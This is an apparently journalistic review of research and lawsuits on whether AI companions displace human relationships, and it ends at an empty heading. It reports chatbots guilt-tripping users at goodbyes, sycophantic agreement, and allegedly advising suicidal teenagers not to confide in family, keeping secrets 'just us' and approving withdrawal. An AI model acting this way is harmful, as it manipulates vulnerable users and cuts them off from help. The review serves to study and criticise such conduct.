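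The team's interviews with 18 users of companion apps are more informative about how the apps might strengthen or displace human relationships. One man's conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, so he picked the fictional character most like her and practised what he wanted to say. He said this helped him organise his thoughts. Others practised difficult conversations with a boss. But one woman no longer saw the need for a circle of friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She said she had tried to put people first but usually ended up alone in bed chatting with the app. Another user had nobody to contact when his chatbot encouraged him to reach out to people.

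### Users who say that AI brought them closer to people

In a 2024 survey of students who used Replika, Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that some credited the app with stimulating their contact with other people. Replika then ran on GPT-3, which was far less capable than today's models. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, notes that some of the students also reported feeling supported and less lonely, but worried about relying on the chatbot too much.

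Such reports deserve some weight, because users know things about their own lives that a loneliness scale doesn't record. A student who says she called her sister after practising with Replika probably did call her. It is much harder for her to judge whether the app has led her to see more of people overall, because she would have to know how her year would have gone without it. A survey of current users also leaves out people who quit because the app didn't help them. People who played word games in the trial by Guingrich and Graziano also reported effects on their social lives.

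Gallup's survey is another reason to be cautious about self-reported helpfulness. Young people who scroll through online content when lonely rated it about as helpful as others rated seeing friends in person, yet it was strong in-person friendships that were associated with less frequent loneliness.

Gault reports that 93% of survey respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, and that digital friendships, meaning those with people they know online, complemented in-person ones rather than replacing them. The researchers wrote that their data do not establish whether AI companions supplement or substitute for human relationships. In most countries, young people were more likely to give their AI companionship a middling rating than a high or a low one. Advice may matter more for help-seeking than companionship does, since 68% had asked AI for advice, about twice as many as had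 used it for company.

Accounts also vary among people in romantic relationships with AI, who might seem the most likely to withdraw from others. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 of them and argues that an AI partner intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in, so some do better, some do worse and others stay much the same. This is plausible but difficult to test with interviews, because a user who was doing well and still is might have done just as well without an AI partner.

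In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse about 8,200 interactions that people had described in Reddit forums on AI companions. They found that damage to offline relationships and disruption of daily life came up more often when people treated the AI as a coach or guardian than when they treated it as a soulmate. Using the AI as a coach may not cause these problems, since people whose lives are already in disorder have more reason to want one.

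New York State's Office for the Aging gave ElliQ, a talking tabletop companion device, to older people, many of them isolated, and reported that users felt less lonely. The pilot had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the device. People tend to join such a scheme when they are feeling particularly lonely, and some would have felt better after a few months anyway. They also got attention from the staff who ran it. Even in the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness fell among people who only answered a daily question about it.

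### Whether isolated people gain the most

New York's pilot reflects the hope that people with few social ties will benefit most from a chatbot, as the compensation hypothesis predicts. A large survey of Japanese adults, cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, offers some support. Users of AI companions reported higher well-being, and the association was strongest among the loneliest people.

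*The Rise of AI Companions* contains a similar result, although its authors interpret it differently. More intensive chatbot use was associated with higher well-being overall, especially among people with few close friends and relatives. The paper's coefficients imply that each additional SD of intensity was associated with 0.36 more well-being for someone whose network was one SD smaller than average, and 0.14 more for someone whose network was one SD larger. The researchers describe this as a sign that heavy chatbot use weakens the benefits of having friends. The results are also consistent with chatbots helping people who have few friends, and a single survey can't show which explanation is right. Stanford HAI's summary, which links intense use among people with small networks to poor well-being, doesn't match these results. People with small networks did have lower well-being than others,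 but the gap was smaller among heavy users.

"Intensity" is also an odd measure of use because it combines time spent with chatbots and agreement with statements such as being proud to tell people about them. A cheerful person may agree with more of these statements. The positive association with well-being disappeared when the researchers analysed the donated conversations.

The compensation hypothesis is mainly about companionship, and there the researchers found no advantage for isolated people. People who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being whether their social networks were small or large, and a Bayesian comparison favoured a model with no difference between the two groups by about 6.5 to 1. If a chatbot's company made up for missing friends, the link between companionship use and lower well-being should have been weaker, or even reversed, among people with few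 friends. Selection could hide a benefit, because the isolated people who turn to a chatbot for company may be the unhappiest ones. Most participants were also under 36, so the result may not apply to older people. Still, the popular claim that isolated people gain most lacks support in the group where researchers have tested it most directly.

Other surveys suggest that network size is only one of several factors related to loneliness. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. Their model used neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), network size, problematic use and other factors to explain about half of the variation in loneliness. How much people used a chatbot did not directly predict how lonely they were.

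Liu and colleagues also sorted these users into seven profiles, which *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) lists. The profiles show that chatbot use is a poor guide to loneliness. "Lonely Light" users are lonely but seldom talk to a chatbot, while "Fulfilled Dependent" users rely on one and seem content. The others are "Disengaged Light", "Well-Adjusted Moderate", "AI-Wary Light", "Lonely Moderate" and "Socially Challenged Frequent". The profiles are useful as descriptions but can't show who benefits from chatbots, because the researchers used loneliness to define them. "Fulfilled Dependent" users, for example, may have been fulfilled before they started using a chatbot.

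Sahandi and Banks grouped 467 people who used AI socially by how close their bond with the AI was. Three quarters of them used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. People with closer bonds felt much more cared for and connected within that relationship, but closeness was only weakly associated with how lonely they were in general. A person may therefore feel close to a chatbot and still be lonely.

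These surveys also don't show what happens to the few relationships that isolated people have. If someone with only two people to call stops calling one of them, she may lose few hours of contact but half of her support, a much greater loss than for someone with ten people to call. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to record whom isolated people talk to before they start using a chatbot and again afterwards.

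## What conversation logs show about companionship and dependence

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to report. Chatbot companies' logs record what people actually typed, and they cover far more users than any survey. But a log that shows a woman telling a chatbot she had nobody else to talk to can't show whether that was true, or whether she rang her sister an hour later.

Researchers can use conversation logs to measure what users write, how the model replies, or what happens to users afterwards. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns what users and models write, which cannot establish that anyone lost a relationship.

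### How researchers classify conversations they don't read

Researchers ask a language model written questions about each conversation and collect only its answers. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used 25 such questions, which they call classifiers. Five are broad, such as whether a conversation suggests loneliness or dependence on the chatbot. If the answer to a relevant broad question is yes, the model also answers narrower ones, such as whether the user prefers the chatbot to people for emotional discussions, or whether the chatbot calls the user "honey". The team ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading the conversations.

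*Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic tool that can also find patterns nobody thought to ask about. A model writes a short description of each conversation, software groups similar descriptions, and a model then summarises each group. The researchers see the summaries but not the conversations.

Classifiers make mistakes, and long conversations give them more chances to. When Phang and colleagues analysed conversations from the four-week trial that Fang and colleagues also reported, one flagged message was enough to flag a whole conversation. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages would wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 33% of forty-message ones. Heavy users, who tend to have longer conversations, would then look more emotional than they are. To check for this, the researchers calculated how often a random sample of K messages from a conversation would include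 a flagged one. If m of the N messages have a flag:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With one flagged message out of 40 and a sample of 10, the conversation scores 0.25 instead of 1. The adjustment lowered the heaviest users' scores relative to everyone else's, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

Even a perfect classifier could use only what is in the chat. Suppose one man writes "you're the only one who gets me" after an argument with his wife, and they make up the next morning. Another asks for a pasta recipe and a train time, but has not spoken to a friend for a month. A classifier would flag the first man and miss the second. OpenAI acknowledges that signs of risk can also be spread over many messages or buried in ordinary conversation.

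Outside researchers can rarely access company logs. In February 2026, Anthropic began a pilot in which partners, including the evaluator METR, write a fixed set of questions and Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. This lets outsiders choose the questions, but they still depend on the company's data and model.

### How much use is personal

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 1.1 million conversations by topic. OpenAI states that the researchers did not read users' messages. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations. It counts those that people began for emotional or psychological reasons, such as to get coaching, counselling, relationship advice, company or roleplay, and excludes requests to write stories and other content. For a 2026 update, Anthropic took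 conversations from March and April, filtered them for unique users, and counted those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

| What the researchers counted | Product | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships and personal reflection | ChatGPT | 1.9% | Messages |
| Support, advice, company or roleplay | Claude | 2.9% | Conversations |
| Company or roleplay only | Claude | Under 0.5% | Conversations |
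| Guidance on the user's own life | Claude | About 6% | Conversations, filtered for unique users |

The two studies counted different things, so the 6% does not mean that personal use of Claude doubled in a year. The 2026 update included any request for advice about the person's own life, such as a financial or legal question, whether or not they had an emotional reason for asking. The ChatGPT figure comes from Zhao and colleagues, who also report much larger shares for practical guidance (28.8%), seeking information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%). The ChatGPT figure contradicts a well-known *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. That article drew on posts in online forums, where people are more likely to write about an AI confidant than about routine uses such as help with a spreadsheet formula.

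Shares of messages or conversations are also a poor guide to how many people use a chatbot this way. Suppose everyone has 30 conversations a month and 2.9% of all conversations are personal. If chance alone decides which ones are personal, about 59% of users will have at least one that month (1 − 0.971³⁰). If all the personal conversations come from people who discuss nothing else, only 2.9% of users will have one. The true figure could be anywhere between these two.

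People also drift into personal conversations without planning to. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, 47.8% of chat donors who did not name companionship as their main use of Character.AI had donated at least one companion-like conversation. Anthropic noticed that long coaching and counselling conversations with Claude occasionally turned into companionship. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which examined participants' conversations over time, found that they used ChatGPT as a companion less often than in other roles, though this use was gradually rising. Roleplay made up 43.3% of the companion conversations and mental health 24.3%.

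On a service with 100 million conversations a day, even a share as small as 0.5% is half a million conversations. Claude's share is probably low for the industry because Anthropic trains it to discourage romantic and sexual roleplay. Companion apps are made for the kind of conversation that these figures show is rare on Claude.

Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment suggests that chatbots could have a considerable effect on most people's relationships despite these low shares. Loneliness fell when people gave up AI assistants that they had used mainly for practical tasks. If AI displaces small favours and questions between people, this would appear in the logs as millions of requests for recipes and help with emails, which all of these studies count as impersonal.

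### Heavy users of ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues compared "power users" of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with it aloud, with a control group of randomly sampled voice users. Power users had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day, and the researchers followed all their later voice conversations. Power users' conversations triggered every classifier more often than the control group's did, and some more than twice as often.

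Emotional conversation was rare even among most power users. For about 6,000 of them who mainly spoke English, the researchers measured what share of each person's conversations triggered each classifier. For most classifiers, the typical user's share was below 1%. In the top tenth it was much higher, and for a few people it passed 50%. These people would barely affect an average over all users or the results of most trials, because a trial with a thousand participants may include only a handful of them.

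The researchers matched logs to a survey to check whether the classifiers picked up anything that users themselves would recognise. In November 2024, 4,076 people across both groups answered an 11-question pop-up survey on ChatGPT's website. OpenAI could link their answers to their conversations through internal user numbers. About 400 of the respondents were power users who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend expressed affection for it and sought its support in a larger share of their conversations.

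This match makes the classifiers more believable as a measure of how people feel about ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how those feelings relate to their lives outside the chat. The survey asked whether ChatGPT had changed people's desire to interact with others, but not how often they saw anyone. Answering was voluntary, and the survey appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones. Power users and the control group gave broadly similar answers, and only a minority of each group called ChatGPT a friend.

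Phang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each power user's daily record to see whether emotional content became more or less common. Emotional content stayed level or declined for most people and rose for a small group. The declines may partly reflect how people entered the study, since someone who joined on an unusually talkative day would probably have talked less later anyway. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the increases came from the model or from events in users' lives.

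Their results for voice show how easily logs can mislead about causes. In ordinary use, voice conversations triggered most classifiers three to ten times as often as text conversations. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more emotion. People who want an emotional conversation apparently tend to choose voice. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) reports that the top tenth of users by time were more than twice as likely as the bottom tenth to seek emotional support from ChatGPT, perhaps because people who want that support spend more time using it.

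### Company estimates of emotional dependence

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI treats this as a sign of emotional dependence, which it calls emotional reliance. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

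OpenAI's guidelines describe the concern as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. The estimate counts what users write, so it doesn't directly measure whether ChatGPT displaces other parts of their lives. If a man cancels dinner with friends to keep talking to ChatGPT, a classifier can detect that only if he mentions it.

The estimate is also uncertain because such messages are rare. Suppose 500 of every million users are attached in this way, and a classifier finds 450 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, or about 1,000 people. The company would then report 0.15%, three times the true share, and most of the people it counted would have been flagged wrongly. OpenAI says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough of the real cases, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.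 The post gives no error rates, so the true number could be well below 1.2 million, or above it if the classifier misses many people.

OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the share of replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80%. Under those guidelines, if a user says he prefers AI to people, the reply should encourage contact with others. The estimate is good evidence that ChatGPT's replies moved closer to what OpenAI wanted, although OpenAI both wrote the guidelines and measured compliance with them. The company did not report whether more users then contacted a friend.

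Anthropic's figures come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A smaller model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, and Claude rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales. Severe attachment, with statements such as "I don't know who I am without you", appeared in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, according to Anthropic's summary. Severe reliance, where a user seems unable to get through the day without Claude, appeared in about 1 in 2,500. These rates are shares of conversations, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.15%, which is a share of people. They are also less exact than they look, because although over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, that measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing on a scale with only four levels.

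The summaries of these conversations are more informative about help-seeking than the rates are. People with moderate or severe attachment most often gave Claude the role of substitute therapist, ahead of romantic partner. Some of the most reliant users dismissed the help they had, saying that therapy had not worked in six years or that family "wouldn't be helpful". Some avoided other people's help even though Claude recommended it. In most of the conversations showing moderate or severe reliance, the person appeared to have some human support, but with gaps. In about a quarter, human support seemed to be absent, broken off or rejected.

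This could be a late stage of displacement, in which AI has replaced most of a person's other support, or these people may have turned to AI after other help failed them. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation on its own, so they couldn't see whether the same person had more support a year earlier.

### Advice about the people in users' lives

Sharma and colleagues mainly studied what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their values. They mostly measured the potential for this, from what the user asked for and how Claude replied. Severe potential was rare, from about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs to 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. But moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle,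 compared with under 1% of those about software development.

Many of these conversations are about someone who isn't there to give their side. The doubtful beliefs Claude encouraged were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. In some conversations it labelled a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. In others it wrote messages to partners and relatives, which users seemed to send word for word. Users usually asked for these judgments and messages, and seldom objected to them. A chatbot could plausibly damage a relationship this way even if the user spends little time with it, which fits Fréget's suggestion that AI conversations can reinforce a grievance.

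A small number of people came back to the same conversation and described what happened next, so the logs contain some evidence of outcomes. Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of about 50 cases, Claude had written or coached messages that people then sent to love interests, former partners or family. Many regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", and some reported rejection, worse conflict or being blocked. These are users' own accounts, and some of the relationships were surely in trouble already. The researchers consider the rate a likely minimum, since most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot. People whose message went well may not report back either, so the logs can't show how often such help does good.

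Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when there were signs that the user had acted on the advice and regretted it. A company that trains its model on immediate ratings could therefore reward advice that users later regret. Rated conversations also showed more potential for disempowerment in late 2025 than in late 2024, but the people who give ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters.

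Anthropic's 2026 update also measured sycophancy, by checking whether Claude was willing to push back and kept its position when challenged. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations that sought personal guidance. The rate was 25% in those about relationships, where Claude usually hears one side, and only conversations about spirituality had a higher rate (38%).

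In the 2025 study, users' messages became slightly more positive between the start and end of coaching, counselling and companionship conversations. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude doesn't generally reinforce negative patterns, but also noted that people often open with the problem and then discuss it in calmer language.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The company studies cover general-purpose assistants. To study companion apps, researchers have used chats that users donated or posted online, and have tested the apps themselves. Renwen Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected more than 35,000 conversation excerpts that Replika users had shared online, and sorted the chatbot's harmful behaviour into six categories: harassment and violence, verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm, misinformation, violations of privacy, and "relational transgression". The last is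 the most relevant to relationships, because it includes manipulation, attempts at control and claims of infidelity.

The taxonomy describes what the chatbot wrote. It can't measure how common each behaviour is, because people post the replies that shock or amuse them rather than the many dull ones. It is more useful as a list of what to test for, and it includes behaviour that a search for banned words would miss, such as sulky replies when a user mentions going on a date.

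In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps. The chatbots answered roughly two in five with an emotional tactic to keep the user talking. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted that the user would miss something interesting, and some described the character grabbing the user's arm.

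The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with about 3,300 US adults. Manipulative replies increased users' activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times compared with a neutral farewell. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did, so some people stayed to find out what the chatbot meant and others to argue with it. The tactics also made people more inclined to stop using the app.

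Because the researchers randomly assigned the replies, these experiments show that a chatbot's wording can keep people in a conversation they had meant to end. The extra time was short, and the participants were in a study, where staying didn't mean missing plans with a friend. For someone who uses a companion app every evening, a few more minutes at each goodbye could add up to hours over a year, but nobody has measured whether those hours replace time with other people, sleep or television.

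## Transcripts in which chatbots discouraged outside support

Studies of company logs mostly analyze each conversation separately, so they can't show how one person's chats progressed from homework questions to a crisis. Lawsuits can show this when relatives find months of chats after a death and their lawyers quote them in court, though the lawyers choose which passages to quote. Most of what follows is allegation from these lawsuits, and no court has yet decided whether a chatbot caused any of the deaths.

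### The suits against Character.AI

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleges that he became withdrawn, left his school basketball team and spent more and more time alone with the app. The character told him it loved him, and in their last exchange it asked him to "come home" to it.

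The New York Times reported an earlier exchange in which he mentioned suicide. The character told him not to talk like that and said it would die if it lost him. It discouraged suicide by appealing to its own loss, and didn't suggest telling a parent or ringing a helpline. The newspaper also reported that he saw a therapist five times but preferred to discuss his problems with the character. None of these passages criticises his parents, and the alleged harm comes from a romance that largely excluded other people.

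In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, two Texas families alleged that a Character.AI chatbot attacked parents more directly. When a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, the chatbot allegedly replied that it was not surprised when it read about children killing their parents, and that it had "no hope" for his parents.

The judge in the Garcia case let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes her as rejecting Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Her ruling was slightly narrower, since she was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that early stage. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and families in Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not disclose the terms, and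 the settlement did not determine whether the conversations caused Sewell's death.

### Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. Their *First Amended Complaint* quotes his conversations with ChatGPT at length. He started using it regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and the rules of the road. By late autumn he was writing about feeling nothing after the deaths of his grandmother and dog. He also wrote that he lived for his family and wanted to see how their lives turned out. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, according to the complaint.

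Several of the quoted replies concern other people in Adam's life. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT answered that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that it had seen everything and was still his friend. When he said nobody else knew about his suicide attempts, it thanked him for his trust. After he had a difficult talk with his mother about his mental health, it told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain.

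Minutes later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and proposed that their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him. It offered to help him work out who might be safest to talk to in real life, or to keep it "just us".

The Raines argue that this followed from OpenAI's deliberate choices. They allege that in May 2024 the company replaced a rule to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". Such a change could be reasonable, since a flat refusal may leave a distressed person feeling more alone. But a model that must keep talking also needs to encourage the person to involve other people, and the Raines allege that ChatGPT often discouraged this.

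### The seven suits of November 2025

On 6 November 2025, seven more people or their families sued OpenAI in California. Four had died by suicide, and three survived what the suits describe as delusions or breakdowns. One of the dead was Zane Shamblin, aged 23. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), his family alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o.

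TechCrunch published several of the quoted exchanges later that month. When Shamblin felt guilty about not contacting his mother on her birthday, ChatGPT told him he didn't owe anyone his presence just because of a date on the calendar, and that feeling "real" mattered more than a forced text. On the morning he died, after he said that it was time, ChatGPT wrote him an approving farewell. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes this message from the suit.

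Two of the other suits concern withdrawal from family or care. Joseph Ceccanti asked about seeing a therapist. His family alleges that ChatGPT did not help him find one and encouraged him to keep confiding in it, as "real friends" do. Hannah Madden, who survived, alleges that ChatGPT told her that her family were not real people and offered to guide her through a ritual to release herself from them.

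In February 2026 a California judge granted a petition to combine the pretrial work on these suits and the Raines' case. The *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the cases. They came from four counties and will now go through the San Francisco court together, according to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs. By 1 December 2026 the coordinated proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Raine and Shamblin cases are among them, and both are unresolved.

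### Later cases

In a federal lawsuit, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because the family had also sued in state court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He ruled only that the state proceedings would not settle every claim, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), so the decision does not address whether the allegations are true.

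More suits followed that year. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's June suit. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

In October, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued over his death in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT for schoolwork and photo captions since 2023. The suit alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT became a philosophy mentor to him and introduced dark ideas about existence that he had not asked about. His father told KQED that the conversations convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*,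 2026). When Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT allegedly did not end the conversation or alert emergency services.

Tech Justice Law filed two other suits in the same week, for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who allege that months of conversation brought on psychosis. Both are recovering. The group expects all three cases to join those before Judge Schulman.

Eight states also sued OpenAI that week, following Florida's suit in June. They mainly allege that OpenAI made false claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that it used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to increase engagement and build dependency. The states filed separately, so their courts may reach different conclusions.

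### Five recurring moves

The passages about other people fall into five groups, which overlap.

| What the chatbot does | Alleged example |
|---|---|
| Presents itself as the one who understands | ChatGPT told Adam Raine that his brother knew only part of him |
| Casts doubt on family | ChatGPT endorsed Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him |
| Advises against telling someone | ChatGPT told Adam Raine it was wise not to open up to his mother |
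| Approves of withdrawal | ChatGPT told Shamblin that he did not owe anyone his presence |
| Offers itself in place of other help | ChatGPT encouraged Ceccanti to keep confiding in it when he asked about therapy |

The pastor's case doesn't fit the table well because he does not appear to allege that ChatGPT criticised doctors, only that its advice led him to put off seeing one. A chatbot can delay help-seeking just by giving an answer that seems good enough, and a search of transcripts for hostile remarks about other people would miss this. The Habib suit also differs, because it concerns a bleak view of life among people in general, and the published accounts quote no remarks against his parents or friends.

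### How agreement turns into discouragement

A chatbot can discourage users from seeking outside support without being designed to isolate them. The exchanges about Adam Raine's mother show how such replies can develop from ordinary expressions of sympathy.

On 24 March 2025, Adam wrote that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury without mentioning it, and that she hadn't said anything. ChatGPT agreed that this hurt, as a kind friend might. But it also described her as "the one person who should be paying attention" and told Adam that he was not invisible to it. ChatGPT had only his side of the story, and it didn't raise the possibility that his mother hadn't seen the injury.

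Three days later Adam told ChatGPT about the difficult talk with his mother. By then the conversation contained an account in which she overlooked him and ChatGPT did not. A language model writes replies that fit the text it has been given, including its own earlier replies if they are still in that text or stored in its memory. Advice not to confide in her fit that account. It also matched what Adam probably felt just after a painful conversation, so a model that tends to agree with users would be likely to give it.

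The chatbot moves in small steps from sympathising with his disappointment to judging his mother, and then treats that judgement as a reason not to tell her. An equally warm reply could have said that being overlooked hurts, that she may not have seen the injury, and that telling her in words would give her a chance to help.

In a blog post on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later. This makes an unintended drift plausible, but it doesn't rule out the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI knowingly chose features that encourage dependence. Transcripts can't settle that question because they contain only the conversation.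 Internal documents and testimony would be better evidence of the company's reasons.

### What the companies say in reply

OpenAI first responded to the Raines with sympathy and said it was reviewing their filing, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It argued that Adam's full chat history showed ChatGPT directing him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he said he had reached out to people who ignored him, that he broke OpenAI's terms of use, and that the complaint quoted selectively.

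The complaint acknowledges that ChatGPT made many referrals, so their number is probably not the real dispute. It describes ChatGPT answering a series of explicit messages with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help" and then continuing the conversation. It also acknowledges that ChatGPT suggested medical attention more than once.

A hundred referrals is a substantial number, but hard to interpret without knowing how many messages called for one. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. If each referral was a response to a different flagged message, 100 would cover about 27% of them. That could still be reasonable, since one referral can serve for several messages sent minutes apart. Some of the 377 may also have been false alarms, since only 23 were flagged with more than 90% confidence.

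Even a referral after every flagged message would not answer the allegation that the chatbot advised Adam not to confide in his mother. On 27 March, he was thinking about telling her, and she lived in the same house. A helpline number given on another day doesn't cancel that advice. The "just us" reply shows why counting referrals is a poor test. It offers to help him find someone to talk to, so a generous count might include it, but it also offers him an easier way to keep the secret.

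The complaint itself supports OpenAI's point about earlier suicidal thoughts, quoting Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This makes it harder to attribute his death to ChatGPT alone, but it doesn't excuse the replies, because someone with a long history of suicidal thoughts has a greater need for other people to know about them.

OpenAI's claim that people ignored Adam is weaker because it relies on what he told ChatGPT. He could have been mistaken about what they had noticed, as he may have been about his mother. OpenAI is using the same one-sided account as evidence that ChatGPT should have questioned. If the claim is true, though, ChatGPT may have displaced less support than his parents believe.

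The argument from the terms of use bears more on legal responsibility than on what happened. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm. These terms are unlikely to protect a suicidal teenager, who has probably not read them. Character.AI similarly pointed to notices that its characters were not real, but Sewell Setzer could have known this and still preferred the character's company.

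OpenAI also argues in the coordinated cases that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Under strict product liability, plaintiffs must prove that a product was defective and caused harm, but not that its maker was careless. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. If the court agreed with OpenAI, the families would have to rely on other claims, such as negligence. Neither outcome would show how often ChatGPT discourages people from seeking help.

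### What a transcript can and can't establish

If the quotations are accurate, they show that chatbots sometimes discourage people from turning to others. OpenAI objects that they lack context, but that objection doesn't dispute that ChatGPT wrote them. Transcripts also preserve the order of events, which surveys usually don't. Adam wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, and ChatGPT then advised against it. Because his wish to involve someone came first, this is better evidence of interference with help-seeking than a correlation between loneliness and heavy use.

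The transcripts don't show whether he would have told his mother his secret that evening if ChatGPT had answered differently.

Other events in a person's life also make it harder to tell what effect a chatbot had. The New York Times reported that Adam had a hard year in which his basketball team dropped him and an illness led him to finish the school year online. Both changes would have reduced his contact with friends whether or not he used ChatGPT. Lawyers for Habib's family report that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. But investigators can easily miss a cause that a teenager kept to himself, so this finding doesn't establish that ChatGPT was responsible.

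The number of suits is also weak evidence of whether ChatGPT contributes to suicide. If it had no effect, about 72,000 of its 800 million weekly users would still die by suicide each year, assuming a rate equal to the world average of about 9 per 100,000. Many would have talked to it about their troubles. Lawyers could therefore find distressing last conversations whether ChatGPT was harmless or contributed to thousands of deaths, so the content of its replies deserves attention rather than the number of suits.

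The lawsuits can't show how often chatbots discourage outside support, because cases reach court only when something has gone badly wrong, someone finds the chats, and a lawyer thinks the case is worth pursuing. A user whom ChatGPT persuaded to call his sister would have no reason to sue. Studies of chat logs are a better guide, though they also have gaps.

The complaints also need careful reading. The Raines' lawyers quote from a harmful answer ChatGPT gave in one exchange, but they reduce its previous reply to a bracketed note that ChatGPT initially resisted and provided crisis resources. They also date a conversation about Adam's parents inconsistently, placing it five days before his death in one passage and the day before his death in another. Neither problem makes the quotations false, but readers need the whole conversation to judge how typical the quoted replies were.

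### Conversations that led people to help

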